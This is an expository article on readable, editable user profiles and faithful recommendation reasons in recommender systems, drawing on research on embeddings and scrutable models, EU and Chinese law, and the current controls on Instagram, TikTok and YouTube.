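# Transparent user profiles and visible recommendation reasons in recommender systems

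## How a recommender represents a person, and why the person cannot see it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs, news stories or products, for a particular person. To choose among millions of items, it needs a record of what the person likes. In most large systems that record is a list of numbers that neither the person nor the engineers can read. For more than twenty years, researchers have looked for ways to replace or supplement it with something people can read and correct, and to tell people truthfully why an item appeared. Following a single recommendation from start to finish makes their proposals easier to understand.

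### The path of one video

Suppose Ana opens a video app and sees a clip of someone rolling out fresh pasta near the top of her feed. The app logs how long she watched earlier clips, when she scrolled on, and what she liked or shared, and it placed this clip largely on the basis of that log. Part of the log is explicit feedback, which a person gives to express a preference, such as a like or a tap on "Not Interested". The rest is implicit feedback, ordinary behaviour from which the system infers a preference. For example, it treats a video watched to the end as a sign of interest, although Ana may have let the video play because her hands were too messy to scroll.

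TikTok relies heavily on implicit feedback, and its documentation tells users that simply enjoying the app is the best way to shape the For You feed. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of implicit and explicit feedback. They ran automated accounts on TikTok's mobile app and gave each a history of interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then cloned the accounts and made clones with identical histories behave differently over the next 200 videos. Some skipped every video, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". Both behaviours reduced the amount of topic video, and the button usually reduced it more, even though those accounts had just watched the videos. But the button sits in the share menu or behind a long press, where many people will never find it. When accounts stopped objecting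 and began watching the topic again, many soon had feeds full of it. In those accounts, the earlier objections had little effect once viewing resumed, though this may be a reasonable response to renewed interest.

The next step turns the log into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a user or an item. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its For You feed, so outsiders can describe this step in some detail. According to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, one network takes in the user's features and engagement history and averages its output into a single list of numbers. A much simpler network produces a list for each post and its author. If Ana's pasta clip were a post on X, she and the clip would each now be represented by a list of numbers, and the system could compute how well the two fit.

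Next, the system collects candidate items, which X draws from two sources. A store called Thunder holds the last 48 hours of posts and supplies those from accounts the user follows. A component called Phoenix searches posts from other accounts for ones that suit the user's embedding. The pasta clip could come from either source, and a later explanation should reflect which one, since "you follow this cook" and "this resembles what you watch" are different reasons.

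The system then ranks the candidates. A model predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each one, and the system combines these predictions into a weighted score. In a description of X's system reposted by HackerNoon, X's engineers report that they removed every hand-made feature, so that a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) works directly from the user's engagement history. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists individual predictions, such as how likely someone is to comment, turn on a video's sound or visit the author's profile. It also names signals behind each prediction, such as how often that person has clicked to comment before. A designer can readily turn these named counts into a reason to show the user. With X's transformer, the designer has the engagement history and the predictions,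 but must work out how the model got from one to the other.

Fixed rules also shape the order. X lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, as codepointer notes. *x algorithm*, a copy of X's published code notes, describes a module that places advertisements and keeps them away from sensitive content, and a record of which posts the user has already seen. So the clip may be third in Ana's feed partly because she had already seen a higher-scoring one yesterday, which no description of her tastes would explain.

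### Why the app cannot simply print the embedding

The app can't simply show Ana her embedding with a label on each number, because different numbers can produce the same predictions. Suppose Ana's embedding is (2, 1) and the pasta clip's is (3, −1). A common way to compute the fit is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds the results: 2×3 + 1×(−1) = 5. If we halve the first number in every user's embedding and double it in every item's, Ana becomes (1, 1), the clip becomes (6, −1), and the fit is still 5. If we instead rotate all the original embeddings by a quarter turn, Ana becomes (−1, 2), the clip becomes (1, 3), and the fit is again 5. Both changes leave every prediction for every user and item the same, but Ana's first number changes from 2 to 1 in the first case and to −1 in the second. The predictions therefore give no basis for labelling that number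 "cooking" or anything else.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that in matrix factorisation, a standard family of recommender models, different embeddings can give the same predictions. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, recording who consumed what. The model learns two smaller tables, A and B, so that XABᵀ comes close to X. The rows of XA are the user embeddings and the rows of B are the item embeddings. For any rotation R, replacing A with AR and B with BR leaves the product ABᵀ unchanged. So does replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, where D is a diagonal matrix that stretches or shrinks each dimension separately. Training usually includes a penalty on large numbers. A penalty on the product ABᵀ still allows any such rescaling, while a penalty on the user and item embeddings separately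 fixes the scale but still allows any rotation.

Instead of the individual numbers, a designer might show Ana what lies near her in the space, with Italian cooking close by and football far away. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. Rotating the space doesn't change cosine similarity, but rescaling can. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, trained a model, and compared several rescalings that leave the recommendations unchanged. The similarities between items differed greatly from one rescaling to another. In an extreme case that they derive mathematically, such a rescaling makes every item similar only to itself.

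*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the fault lies in the training, and proves that the rescaling problem disappears if the model must keep every embedding at length one. This fixes lists of neighbours but does not give the individual numbers a fixed meaning, because the embeddings can still be rotated without changing their lengths or the angles between them. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends more generally that analysts rely on quantities that stay the same under such transformations. Steck and colleagues prove their results only for linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. A well-trained system could therefore show Ana which items or interest tags (short labels such as "Italian cooking") lie close to her, but it could not show her what her seventeenth number means, so she would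 not know how to correct it.

### Three things that go by the name of transparency

Companies and researchers use the word "transparency" for at least three different things. One is a general description of how the system works, such as Meta's page on Instagram or X's published code. A regulator or researcher can use these documents to learn what kinds of signal count, but the documents are the same for every reader and contain nothing about Ana.

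A system can also show Ana a profile of the interests it has inferred about her, as tags or sentences. This profile does not explain why the pasta clip appeared today, since the clip may have come from an account she follows. The remaining option is to give a reason for a single item, as TikTok does with a tool that explains why a particular video appeared. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* welcomed the tool as a step forward but found its explanations as limited in language and scope as those that accompany online advertisements. Even an excellent reason for one video would not show Ana the rest of her profile.

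What Ana sees can have three further properties, and it is easy to build a system with only one of them. Her profile may be readable. Her edits to it may have an effect, so that deleting a tag changes what she sees next. The reasons she is given may be faithful, meaning that they report what actually influenced the recommendation.

Suppose the app has a language model summarize Ana's history as "enjoys Italian cooking and long-distance running", while the ranking model still uses the embedding. Ana can read the summary, and it may well be accurate, but deleting "long-distance running" from it would not change her recommendations. If the app cited her love of Italian cooking as the reason for a recommendation, that would only be a plausible guess.

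Meta writes that tapping "Not Interested" on an Instagram post stops further posts from that author and that the system will try to demote similar content. The user is in effect editing a profile she never sees, and the option doesn't explain why the post appeared.

Amazon's line "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought" is an old and familiar example of a faithful reason shown on its own, without a profile or anything else the user can correct. Tintarev and Masthoff cite it in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* as a transparent explanation because it exposes the data behind the suggestion.

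### Scrutable models and the aims of an explanation

The idea of letting people inspect a system's model of them is older than the modern feed. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, called such models scrutable user models. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) imagined a reader named Jane who wonders why her personalised electronic newspaper has offered her a story about a Flipper film. Kay argued that Jane should be able to open the relevant part of her user model and see the value stored there and where it came from. For example, she might have rated several films about animals highly or ordered some from an online service. Kay's group designed its models to keep the sources of each conclusion and how the system had interpreted them, so that an interface could display both.

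Her main argument was about control. People who know that software has adapted a page to them will wonder what others see and whether they are missing something. She also pointed to the European data protection directive of 1995, which referred to giving people their data in an "intelligible form". *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports on an early qualitative trial of a scrutable teaching system from the same university. Participants could generally understand how the material had adapted to them and how to change it, but the trial also revealed serious difficulties.

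Researchers also began to attach explanations to individual recommendations. Herlocker and colleagues observed in 2000 that many recommender systems gave no insight into how they worked. They tested explanations for film recommendations and found that mentioning a favourite actor or actress was strongly persuasive, though much more so for some people than for others. The field took some time to work out whether explanations should aim to persuade. In 2012, Tintarev and Masthoff distinguished seven aims that an explanation can serve.

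| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system that it is wrong |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system |
| Effectiveness | Help users decide well |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to try or buy the item |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

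Some of these aims support one another, but a designer cannot assume that any two will. Transparency may lower trust if users are not impressed by what they learn about the system. An explanation can also help users decide while revealing nothing about the system. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example of "It is a funny comedy", shown for a film that the software picked by comparing users with one another. The description is true, but it is not why the software recommended the film.

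The two researchers measured effectiveness with a method from Bilgic and Mooney that shows how persuading can conflict with informing. A person reads the explanation and rates the item, then tries the item and rates it again. The smaller the difference between the ratings, the better the explanation informed. If someone expects a five-star film after reading the explanation but gives it three stars after watching, the explanation was persuasive but misleading. A shop that counts only sales would still record a success. In four studies with films and cameras, the researchers also found, contrary to their expectation, that personalizing explanations made them less effective, though it may have made people more satisfied. Asking users whether they like an explanation may therefore not show how well it informs them.

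### The case for a profile in plain language

Explainable recommendation has received sustained attention for two decades, according to Chatti, Guesmi and Muslim (2023) in *Visualization for Recommendation Explainability*. Most of that work kept the hidden numbers and explained their output afterwards. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed replacing the numbers with text. One component turns a person's ratings and other behaviour into a short text, and another recommends items based on that text alone. The text must be short and clear enough for the person to review and edit directly.

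One invented example is a film viewer who liked *The Shawshank Redemption*, *The Piano* and *Star Trek*, and disliked *The Hangover* and *Memento*, among other films. The system's first summary mentions a taste for science fiction and prison films and a dislike of romantic comedies, which leads to suggestions such as *The Waterboy* and *The Green Mile*. The viewer then rewrites the summary to allow refined romantic comedies, rule out drunken antics and ask for hopeful science fiction. The new suggestions include *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival*. Ratings alone could hardly have shown that the drinking put this viewer off *The Hangover*.

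Radlinski and colleagues expect several benefits from written profiles. People could see what information drives their recommendations and delete mistaken inferences, such as a passing interest that still shapes their recommendations weeks later. They would have more reason to edit their profiles if they could see the results improve. Someone whose life has changed could update the profile all at once, or describe what they would like to watch in future rather than what they have watched. New users could start by describing themselves, and anyone could take the text to another service.

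Much of this depends on the recommender using the text alone. If a person's history affects recommendations only through the text, then the person can read all the information the recommender uses about them, and an edit at least reaches the component that chooses the items. A second, hidden channel removes that guarantee. An earlier system by Balog and colleagues turned weighted tags into sentences that users could trim, but Radlinski and colleagues point out in a footnote that its algorithm also relied on tag weights missing from the sentences. They admit that relying strictly on the text has drawbacks. A short text cannot list every film someone has already seen, so a practical system would probably need some side information, if only to avoid repeats.

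Radlinski and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. What people say they prefer often differs from what they choose, so Ana may reject an accurate summary of her behaviour and approve one that predicts it badly. A longer summary captures more but takes more effort to check. When early document-filtering systems let users amend their profiles, the changes did not improve the results. The researchers suspect that the keyword profiles of the time were to blame, which is plausible but was untested.

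In their own small test, they gave LaMDA, a Google language model, three worked examples and then some one-line preferences, and it returned mostly suitable films with short explanations. It also recommended *Se7en* to someone who wanted the murderer involved from the beginning, incorrectly explaining that the film reveals the killer at the start. So a readable profile does not make the reasons faithful. The language model that interprets the profile is itself a neural network, and Ana can see the text that goes into it but not how it weighs one sentence against another.

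According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies of written profiles have found that they produce recommendations about as accurate as those of existing systems, and sometimes more accurate, with a possible advantage for new users. But accuracy scores don't easily show what the profiles leave out. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) generated profiles from people's reviews, and the profiles omitted tastes that reviewers seldom mentioned. The great majority contained only likes, because the average rating in the data was four out of five.

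## Deciding what to show: legal duties and what platforms offer now

Ana's video app has inferred a few dozen interests from her viewing. Its designers must now decide which interests to show her, how finely to divide them, whether to show the viewing behind each one, whether to let her edit them, and whether to give a reason for each clip. The law leaves most of these decisions to them. EU law requires online platforms to publish a general description of how they recommend content, requires the largest ones to offer a feed without profiling, and lets people request a copy of their data. China also requires services to let users choose or delete their tags. Neither the EU nor China requires a reason beside every ordinary post, though some companies now offer one.

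### The designer's choices

The simplest visible profile shows only the strongest interests. Ana can check six tags in a few seconds, and they probably account for much of her feed. But the tags she would most like to remove may be further down. If she once watched several sports betting clips a friend sent her, "sports betting" might rank thirtieth in her profile and still add a clip a day to her feed. She could not remove it if the profile showed only six tags. A complete list would let her find it, but she would have to read through dozens of tags, including some she would rather not display on a crowded train. Inferences about health, religion or sexuality also raise legal problems. A reasonable compromise is to show the strongest interests first and put the rest behind a link.

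The designers must also decide how specific the tags should be. If Ana is tired of diet videos and the only tag that covers them is "food", deleting it will also stop her pasta recommendations. Narrow tags such as "fresh egg pasta" and "low-carb diets" let her correct the profile precisely, but she may have to delete a dozen of them to remove one subject. Each narrow tag is also based on fewer viewings, so more of them will be wrong.

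Showing the evidence helps people judge whether an inference is right. Judy Kay's imagined newspaper reader could see where each value in her profile came from, and Ana would benefit in the same way. If the app shows her that "Italian cooking" rests on eleven clips she watched to the end, she may remember that she let most of them play because her hands were covered in dough. But the list is also a record of what she watched, and anyone who picks up her phone could read it. The app could keep the list one tap away and leave it out of anything she shares.

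Editing lets Ana fix mistakes, but the company then has to make the edits work. If she deletes a tag and still gets clips because of it, she has more reason to feel deceived than if she had never seen the tag. The designers also need to know what she means by an edit. "I don't like running" corrects a mistake about her. "Show me less running" may come from someone who runs every day and wants to think about something else in the evening. A single delete button doesn't distinguish between these requests, although the first should change her profile and the second only her feed.

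The case for giving a reason with each item is partly commercial. Fortune (2015) described how the music service Pandora explained its choice of the Beatles' "Come Together" on a station based on Led Zeppelin, citing blues influences, repetitive melodic phrasing and minor key tonality. The magazine argued that listeners forgive a bad recommendation more easily when they know the reason for it. That is plausible, though the article includes no measurements to support it. The prospect of forgiveness also gives companies a reason to prefer soothing explanations to true ones. Many items are recommended for reasons other than taste. Ana may see a clip because she follows the cook, because it is popular nearby, or because an advertiser paid, so an app that always cites one of her interests will sometimes mislead her.

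### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Its Article 27, as reproduced in Prighter's *Article 27 Recommender system transparency*, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in "plain and intelligible language", together with any options users have to change those parameters. The description must explain why the platform suggests certain information to the user, including at least the most significant criteria.

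Article 27 requires only a general description of why a platform suggests certain information, because the explanation belongs in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everybody. Without that context, the wording could be read as requiring a reason for each item. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters, and notes that platforms must also explain their relative importance. Verfassungsblog (2023) reasonably objected that even useful information may not help people much if it sits in the terms of service.

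Meta also publishes descriptions on separate pages, including *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* and a similar page for Instagram. These are easier to find than a clause in a contract, but not always easy to read. Meta lists "the ratio of engagement counter to vpvd" among the signals that help predict how long someone will spend watching reels, and does not explain the abbreviation. Meta also predicts how informative a post is from a language model's assessment of the post's quality. Meta gives no weights on the Instagram page, so readers learn that comments and time spent both count, but not which counts more.

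Article 38 adds a duty for very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must provide at least one option that is not based on profiling, according to Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*. The DSA uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. It covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences or interests.

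A feed ranked by Ana's inferred interests involves profiling even if she has read and approved every tag, so an editable profile does not satisfy Article 38. It is less clear whether a feed built only from topics she typed in herself involves profiling. Platforms usually offer something simpler. Instagram's "Following" option shows posts that the system has not chosen or ordered for the individual user, and its "Latest" feed on tablets shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

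The same rule applies to online shops that are large enough. Amazon asked the EU courts to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, the part requiring it to offer recommendations without profiling (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Amazon EU Sarl*, 2025). The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed the action in November 2025.

### How hard the alternative may be to find

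The most detailed dispute so far is over where a platform puts the setting for choosing a feed and how long the user's choice lasts. Under Article 27(3), a platform that offers several versions of a feed must let users select and change their preferred version through a "directly and easily accessible" control. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, arguing that the feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram were hard to find and that the apps did not remember the user's choice.

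The District Court of Amsterdam agreed on 2 October 2025. It gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent, so that it stayed in place when someone moved to another section or reopened the app, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). The court also required the option to be easy to reach on the pages where people see the feeds, such as Facebook's homepage and the reels sections. The penalty for failing to comply was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* quotes the court's reasoning that the law is meant to secure "genuine autonomy" for users, and that an option that does not last works against that aim.

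Meta appealed and had the order suspended, as described in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), but Dutch users have had a lasting switch since 1 January 2026. MLex's *Meta faces higher penalty cap in Dutch ruling over non-profiled feeds* (2026) reports that the appeal court upheld the order on 10 March and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind and an example of private enforcement, in which a group goes to a national court without waiting for a regulator.

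The Dutch order, a result of private enforcement, covers only the Netherlands, and Meta changed its apps only there, as the campaign network EDRi complains in *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, could bring about a change in the rest of the EU. It announced in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* that it would examine whether users can easily select and modify their preferred system, and whether the two apps use deception or manipulation to steer people away from the feed that does not use profiling. In May 2026, Meta denied any breach and said that it had made substantial changes and had announced such an option in 2023, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over 'dark patterns'*.

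The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together data protection authorities, also gives guidance on this point in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), finalised that September. The guidelines advise platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards the one that uses profiling. While the other option is on, the platform should stop collecting and processing data to profile the user. Ana's profile should therefore stop growing when she switches personalisation off. If she returns three months later and finds new interests in it, the app has kept profiling her.

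The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has pursued a different part of the DSA in 2026. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok, objecting to its endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook in July, and it wants changes including a recommender less oriented towards engagement, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Instagram and Facebook's addictive design breaches DSA*.

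In November the Commission made further preliminary findings about TikTok's For You feed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that they concern the repeated recommendation of similar videos based on past behaviour, which can lead people into harmful sequences about sadness, isolation or body image. None of these findings depends on whether users can read their profiles, because a company could show every interest it has inferred and still have failed to assess the effects of repeatedly acting on one of them.

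### Access and explanation under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to services of every size and comes closer to requiring a readable profile. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. If the company makes certain automated decisions about them, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit rather than recommendations, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted both rights.

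A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. This explanation was easy to read, but the Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that it was untrue. The information CK received suggested very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

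An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice instead held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex the system, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

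According to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be enough for such an explanation to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For a recommendation, it would name a change in the user's history or profile that would have removed the item, for example "you would not have seen this clip if you had skipped the last four pasta videos".

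Ana probably cannot demand that sentence for an ordinary clip. The right to an explanation that the Court described covers decisions under Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Refusing someone a phone contract can meet that test, but recommending a pasta video almost certainly does not. The European Data Protection Board says that showing someone particular content may count as such a decision, notably when the consequences can be serious. A job site whose ranking keeps suitable vacancies from a candidate seems a more likely example than an entertainment feed, though neither the Court nor the Board has made that distinction.

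Access to the profile does not depend on that test. The Court pointed out that if Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK the profile that led to the refusal, she could obtain it through her right of access, which extends to data a company has generated itself. By the same reasoning, Ana should be able to obtain the interests an app has inferred about her, and to have wrong ones corrected or erased. But she has to ask, and Article 15 does not oblige the app to display those interests with a delete button beside each one.

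The ruling also leaves open whether a company that stores her tastes only as an embedding would have to translate it into words for her. The GDPR requires an "intelligible" answer in plain language, and several hundred unlabelled numbers hardly qualify. A company that already keeps readable tags could answer a request like hers much more easily, which is a modest legal argument for building them.

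Companies often reply that their ranking methods are trade secrets. The Court held that a company relying on secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not permit a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret.

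### China's rule on tags, and a plan in Australia

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022, directly regulate the visible profile. Under Article 17, services must offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. They must also let users choose or delete the recommendation tags that describe their personal characteristics. If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must give an explanation and bear responsibility.

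Article 17 of the Chinese rules goes beyond anything in the DSA, because letting users choose or delete tags in effect requires showing them those tags. But it does not require the service to show the evidence for a tag, let users write their own tags, or give a reason beside each item. It also applies to tags, while many modern systems rank by embeddings. A service could let Ana delete "Italian cooking" and still recommend pasta because her embedding lies close to pasta videos. The wording does not clearly rule this out, though a Chinese regulator might not accept it.

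Hutchinson (2026) reported in September, in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, that the Australian government plans to make algorithmic feeds opt-in. This would reverse the default allowed under Article 38, where a platform may start everyone on the personalised feed as long as people can leave it. The change would not require companies to show anyone a profile, but a readable profile might help them persuade people to switch personalisation on.

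### What platforms show their users

Some of the largest platforms now offer more than EU law requires. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), since updated twice, describes one such feature, called Your Algorithm. Instagram released it in the United States in December 2025 for Reels, its short videos, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Instagram now offers the feature worldwide in English.

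Facebook has a feature of the same name. In October 2026, it added a chatbot that lets users describe what they want to see, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. Meta was also planning a command called "Dear Algo" for Threads, its text-based network, which was still in development when Particle.news published *Meta Introduces Instagram 'Your Algorithm'*.

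The table compares these with TikTok and YouTube, whose entries describe controls in place by 2025, and with Pandora as it worked in 2015.

| Service | What the user sees | What the user can change | Reason for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | An AI-generated summary of topics | Ask for more or less of a topic; add new topics | A label such as "From Running" on posts recommended because of a listed interest |
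| Facebook, Your Algorithm | An automatically generated list of interests | Add or remove topics; describe wishes to a chatbot | None announced with these controls |
| Threads, "Dear Algo" (planned) | No profile announced | Give the feed instructions | None announced |
| TikTok, Manage Topics and "Why this video" | Broad topics chosen by TikTok | How often each topic appears | General causes, such as the user's activity or popularity in the region |
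| YouTube | Watch and search history | Delete or pause the history; reject a video or channel | None as a rule |
| Pandora (2015) | The artist or song behind a station | Approve or reject songs | Musical qualities that the song shares with the station |

Instagram comes closest to combining an editable profile with visible reasons in one system. If Ana sees "From Running" on a post, she can tap the label to see related posts or correct the part of her profile that produced the recommendation. An edit in one part of the app also applies in the others.

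However, Instagram does not say exactly what the summary measures or how much of the ranking it leaves out. The company describes the summary in one place as the topics "influencing" what people see, and in another as the topics Instagram thinks they care about most. These can differ, since Ana may care deeply about a subject that plays little part in the ranking, while a topic she hardly notices may account for a tenth of her feed.

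The labels have a similar problem. "From Running" shows Ana which interest led to the post but not what she did to acquire that interest. If a post has no label, she cannot tell whether it came from an account resembling those she follows, an interest missing from the summary, or something else. Instagram's page also does not explain how long a request to see less of a topic lasts, or whether the request removes the topic or only makes it rarer.

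In 2022, Facebook introduced Show more and Show less buttons for reacting to single posts (Meta, *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*, 2022). It later renamed them Interested and Not interested. These reactions are hard to interpret, because someone who rejects a pasta video may dislike pasta, the presenter or the video's length. Facebook now sometimes asks a follow-up question, which people can answer in their own words. The company says that recommendations then change in real time.

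How long the change lasts is less certain. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a topic receives extra weight for a limited period after someone adds it. This seems reasonable, because people who add "wedding dresses" rarely want to see them indefinitely. But a user who still sees the topic on the list may assume that it counts as much as it did on the first day. Facebook could prevent this misunderstanding by showing the time limit beside the topic.

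TikTok's two tools serve different purposes and are not linked. Manage Topics offers everyone much the same broad categories, such as travel or sports, and lets users say how often each should appear. It records declared interests, those a user has stated, but does not show what TikTok has inferred from viewing. "Why this video" gives reasons for a single clip, but a reason such as the user's own activity does not specify which activity. Ana could learn that the pasta clip appeared because of videos she had watched, but not which videos or what interest TikTok had inferred from them.

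YouTube shows users their watch history but not the interests it infers from it. Ana can find the pasta video in her history and delete it, which corrects the problem precisely if she knows that this video caused it. If she doesn't, she has to guess which of several hundred entries to remove. Instagram would show her the topic "Italian cooking" but not the viewing behind it. She would need to see both on one screen to judge whether the topic belongs in her profile.

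## Building a profile that a person can read

To show Ana the words "Italian cooking" in her profile, an app has to turn thousands of views, likes and skips into a short phrase and decide whether it belongs there. Early systems filled in sentence templates from tags. Later ones had a language model write a summary. Meta now uses a language model to propose interests and other software to check them against what the person did. Language models write more naturally than templates, but it is harder for a reader to tell which of their statements rest on evidence.

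### Tags and sentence templates

*Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019) describes a system that builds a person's profile from the films they have rated and the tags other people have attached to those films. Ratings run from −1 for dislike to 1 for like. Each tag's weight is the person's average rating of the films with that tag.

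The method works for anything with tags. Suppose Ana has rated 40 clips. Ten carry the tag "Italian cooking" and average 0.6, while 36 carry the tag "food" and average 0.5. She evidently likes both, but a short profile has room for only a few statements. The system first discards tags that apply to too few of her clips or whose average might differ from zero by chance. It then scores the rest:

utility = coverage × significance × |weight|

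Coverage is the share of Ana's rated clips that have the tag or the share that lack it, whichever is smaller. It is 10/40 = 0.25 for "Italian cooking" and 4/40 = 0.1 for "food". Significance is the size of the weight divided by its standard error, up to a maximum of 2, so a tag with few or inconsistent ratings scores lower. If both tags reach the maximum, "Italian cooking" scores 0.25 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.30 and "food" scores 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.10. "Food" scores lower because nearly everything Ana rated is about food, so a reader learns little about her from the tag.

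The system picks statements one at a time. After choosing "Italian cooking", it calculates the coverage of the remaining statements without the clips that "Italian cooking" already covers, so "Pasta" is unlikely to be chosen second.

It can also combine two tags. Suppose Ana's cooking clips average 0.4, but those also tagged "diet" average −0.5. The pair gets a weight of −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9, and a template turns this into "You like cooking clips, unless they are about diets". The researchers stopped at pairs because people can easily say what sort of science fiction they like, but would find it odd to be asked what sort of science fiction about space exploration they like. Each sentence in the profile ends with an example the person has rated, which helps when a tag is ambiguous.

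Anyone can trace such a sentence back to the ratings behind it, yet the people it described often disagreed with it. In a test with 122 crowd workers, each person rated between 20 and 80 films and later checked five sentences. Below each sentence were shorter versions, and the person chose the first version that was accurate. Leaving the examples aside, participants accepted 57% of the statements about one tag and only 34% of those about two. For 36% of the one-tag statements, they agreed only with the stated opinion of the example film. Someone can love *The Princess Bride* without liking sword fights in general, and an average over tags doesn't distinguish between the two.

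The tags were also unreliable. For 27% of the one-tag statements, participants rejected the example film, although they had rated it within the previous day. Balog and colleagues suspect that many people disagreed with the tag.

They also measured how a short profile affects recommendation quality. NDCG@5 scores the first five recommendations from 0 to 1, with more credit for putting the best films first. A recommender that used only the five displayed statements scored 0.543, while one that used every candidate statement scored 0.663. Recommending the most popular films to everybody scored 0.721. When the researchers added popularity to both versions of their own system, the scores rose to 0.748 and 0.782 respectively. Five statements were therefore a poor basis for recommendations unless combined with popularity. Quality improved substantially between five and fifteen statements and more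 slowly after that, so a profile of about fifteen statements may be a good compromise. Replacing the statements that participants rejected made no statistically significant difference to the recommendations.

### Profiles written by a language model

Unlike films on a rating site, many items have no tags. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* used the words in people's reviews of films and hotels. Its system, User Profile Recommendation (UPR), extracts a keyword from each review, such as "pool" from "the swimming pool is fantastic", and merges variants such as "pools". It then scores the keywords with a formula close to the one above, except that coverage rises with the number of reviews that mention the keyword. This formula doesn't penalize words that apply to everything, so the researchers had to remove generic ones such as "film" by hand.

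UPR takes the five best keywords and, for each one, gives a language model up to five of the person's reviews. The model, either Llama 2 or Mistral, writes a profile of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A second model, GPT-2, then uses the profile and the title of a film or hotel to predict the person's rating.

Five master's students judged 50 film profiles and 50 hotel profiles. They found 95% of the film profiles fluent, 90% relevant to the reviews and 75% concise. But the students were reading about strangers, so these figures do not show whether people would recognise themselves. The researchers noticed that the profiles written by the language models sometimes included actors or characters who were not in the reviews. Such guesses may improve the recommendations if they are correct, but otherwise they add false statements to somebody's profile.

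The predicted ratings were nearly as accurate as those of systems that use embeddings, so readable text seemed able to replace the embedding. On films, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.944 stars, against 0.925 for matrix factorisation. When the researchers had a language model add a new preference to the profiles of 200 people, more items with the desired feature appeared in the top ten.

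Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) retested these claims in September in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*. They reused the original Llama 2 profiles, so their study tests the recommender, not the writing of the profiles. Accuracy was similar to the original study's, with an error of 0.952 on films and 0.809 on hotels, compared with 0.944 and 0.804. The film results barely changed when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

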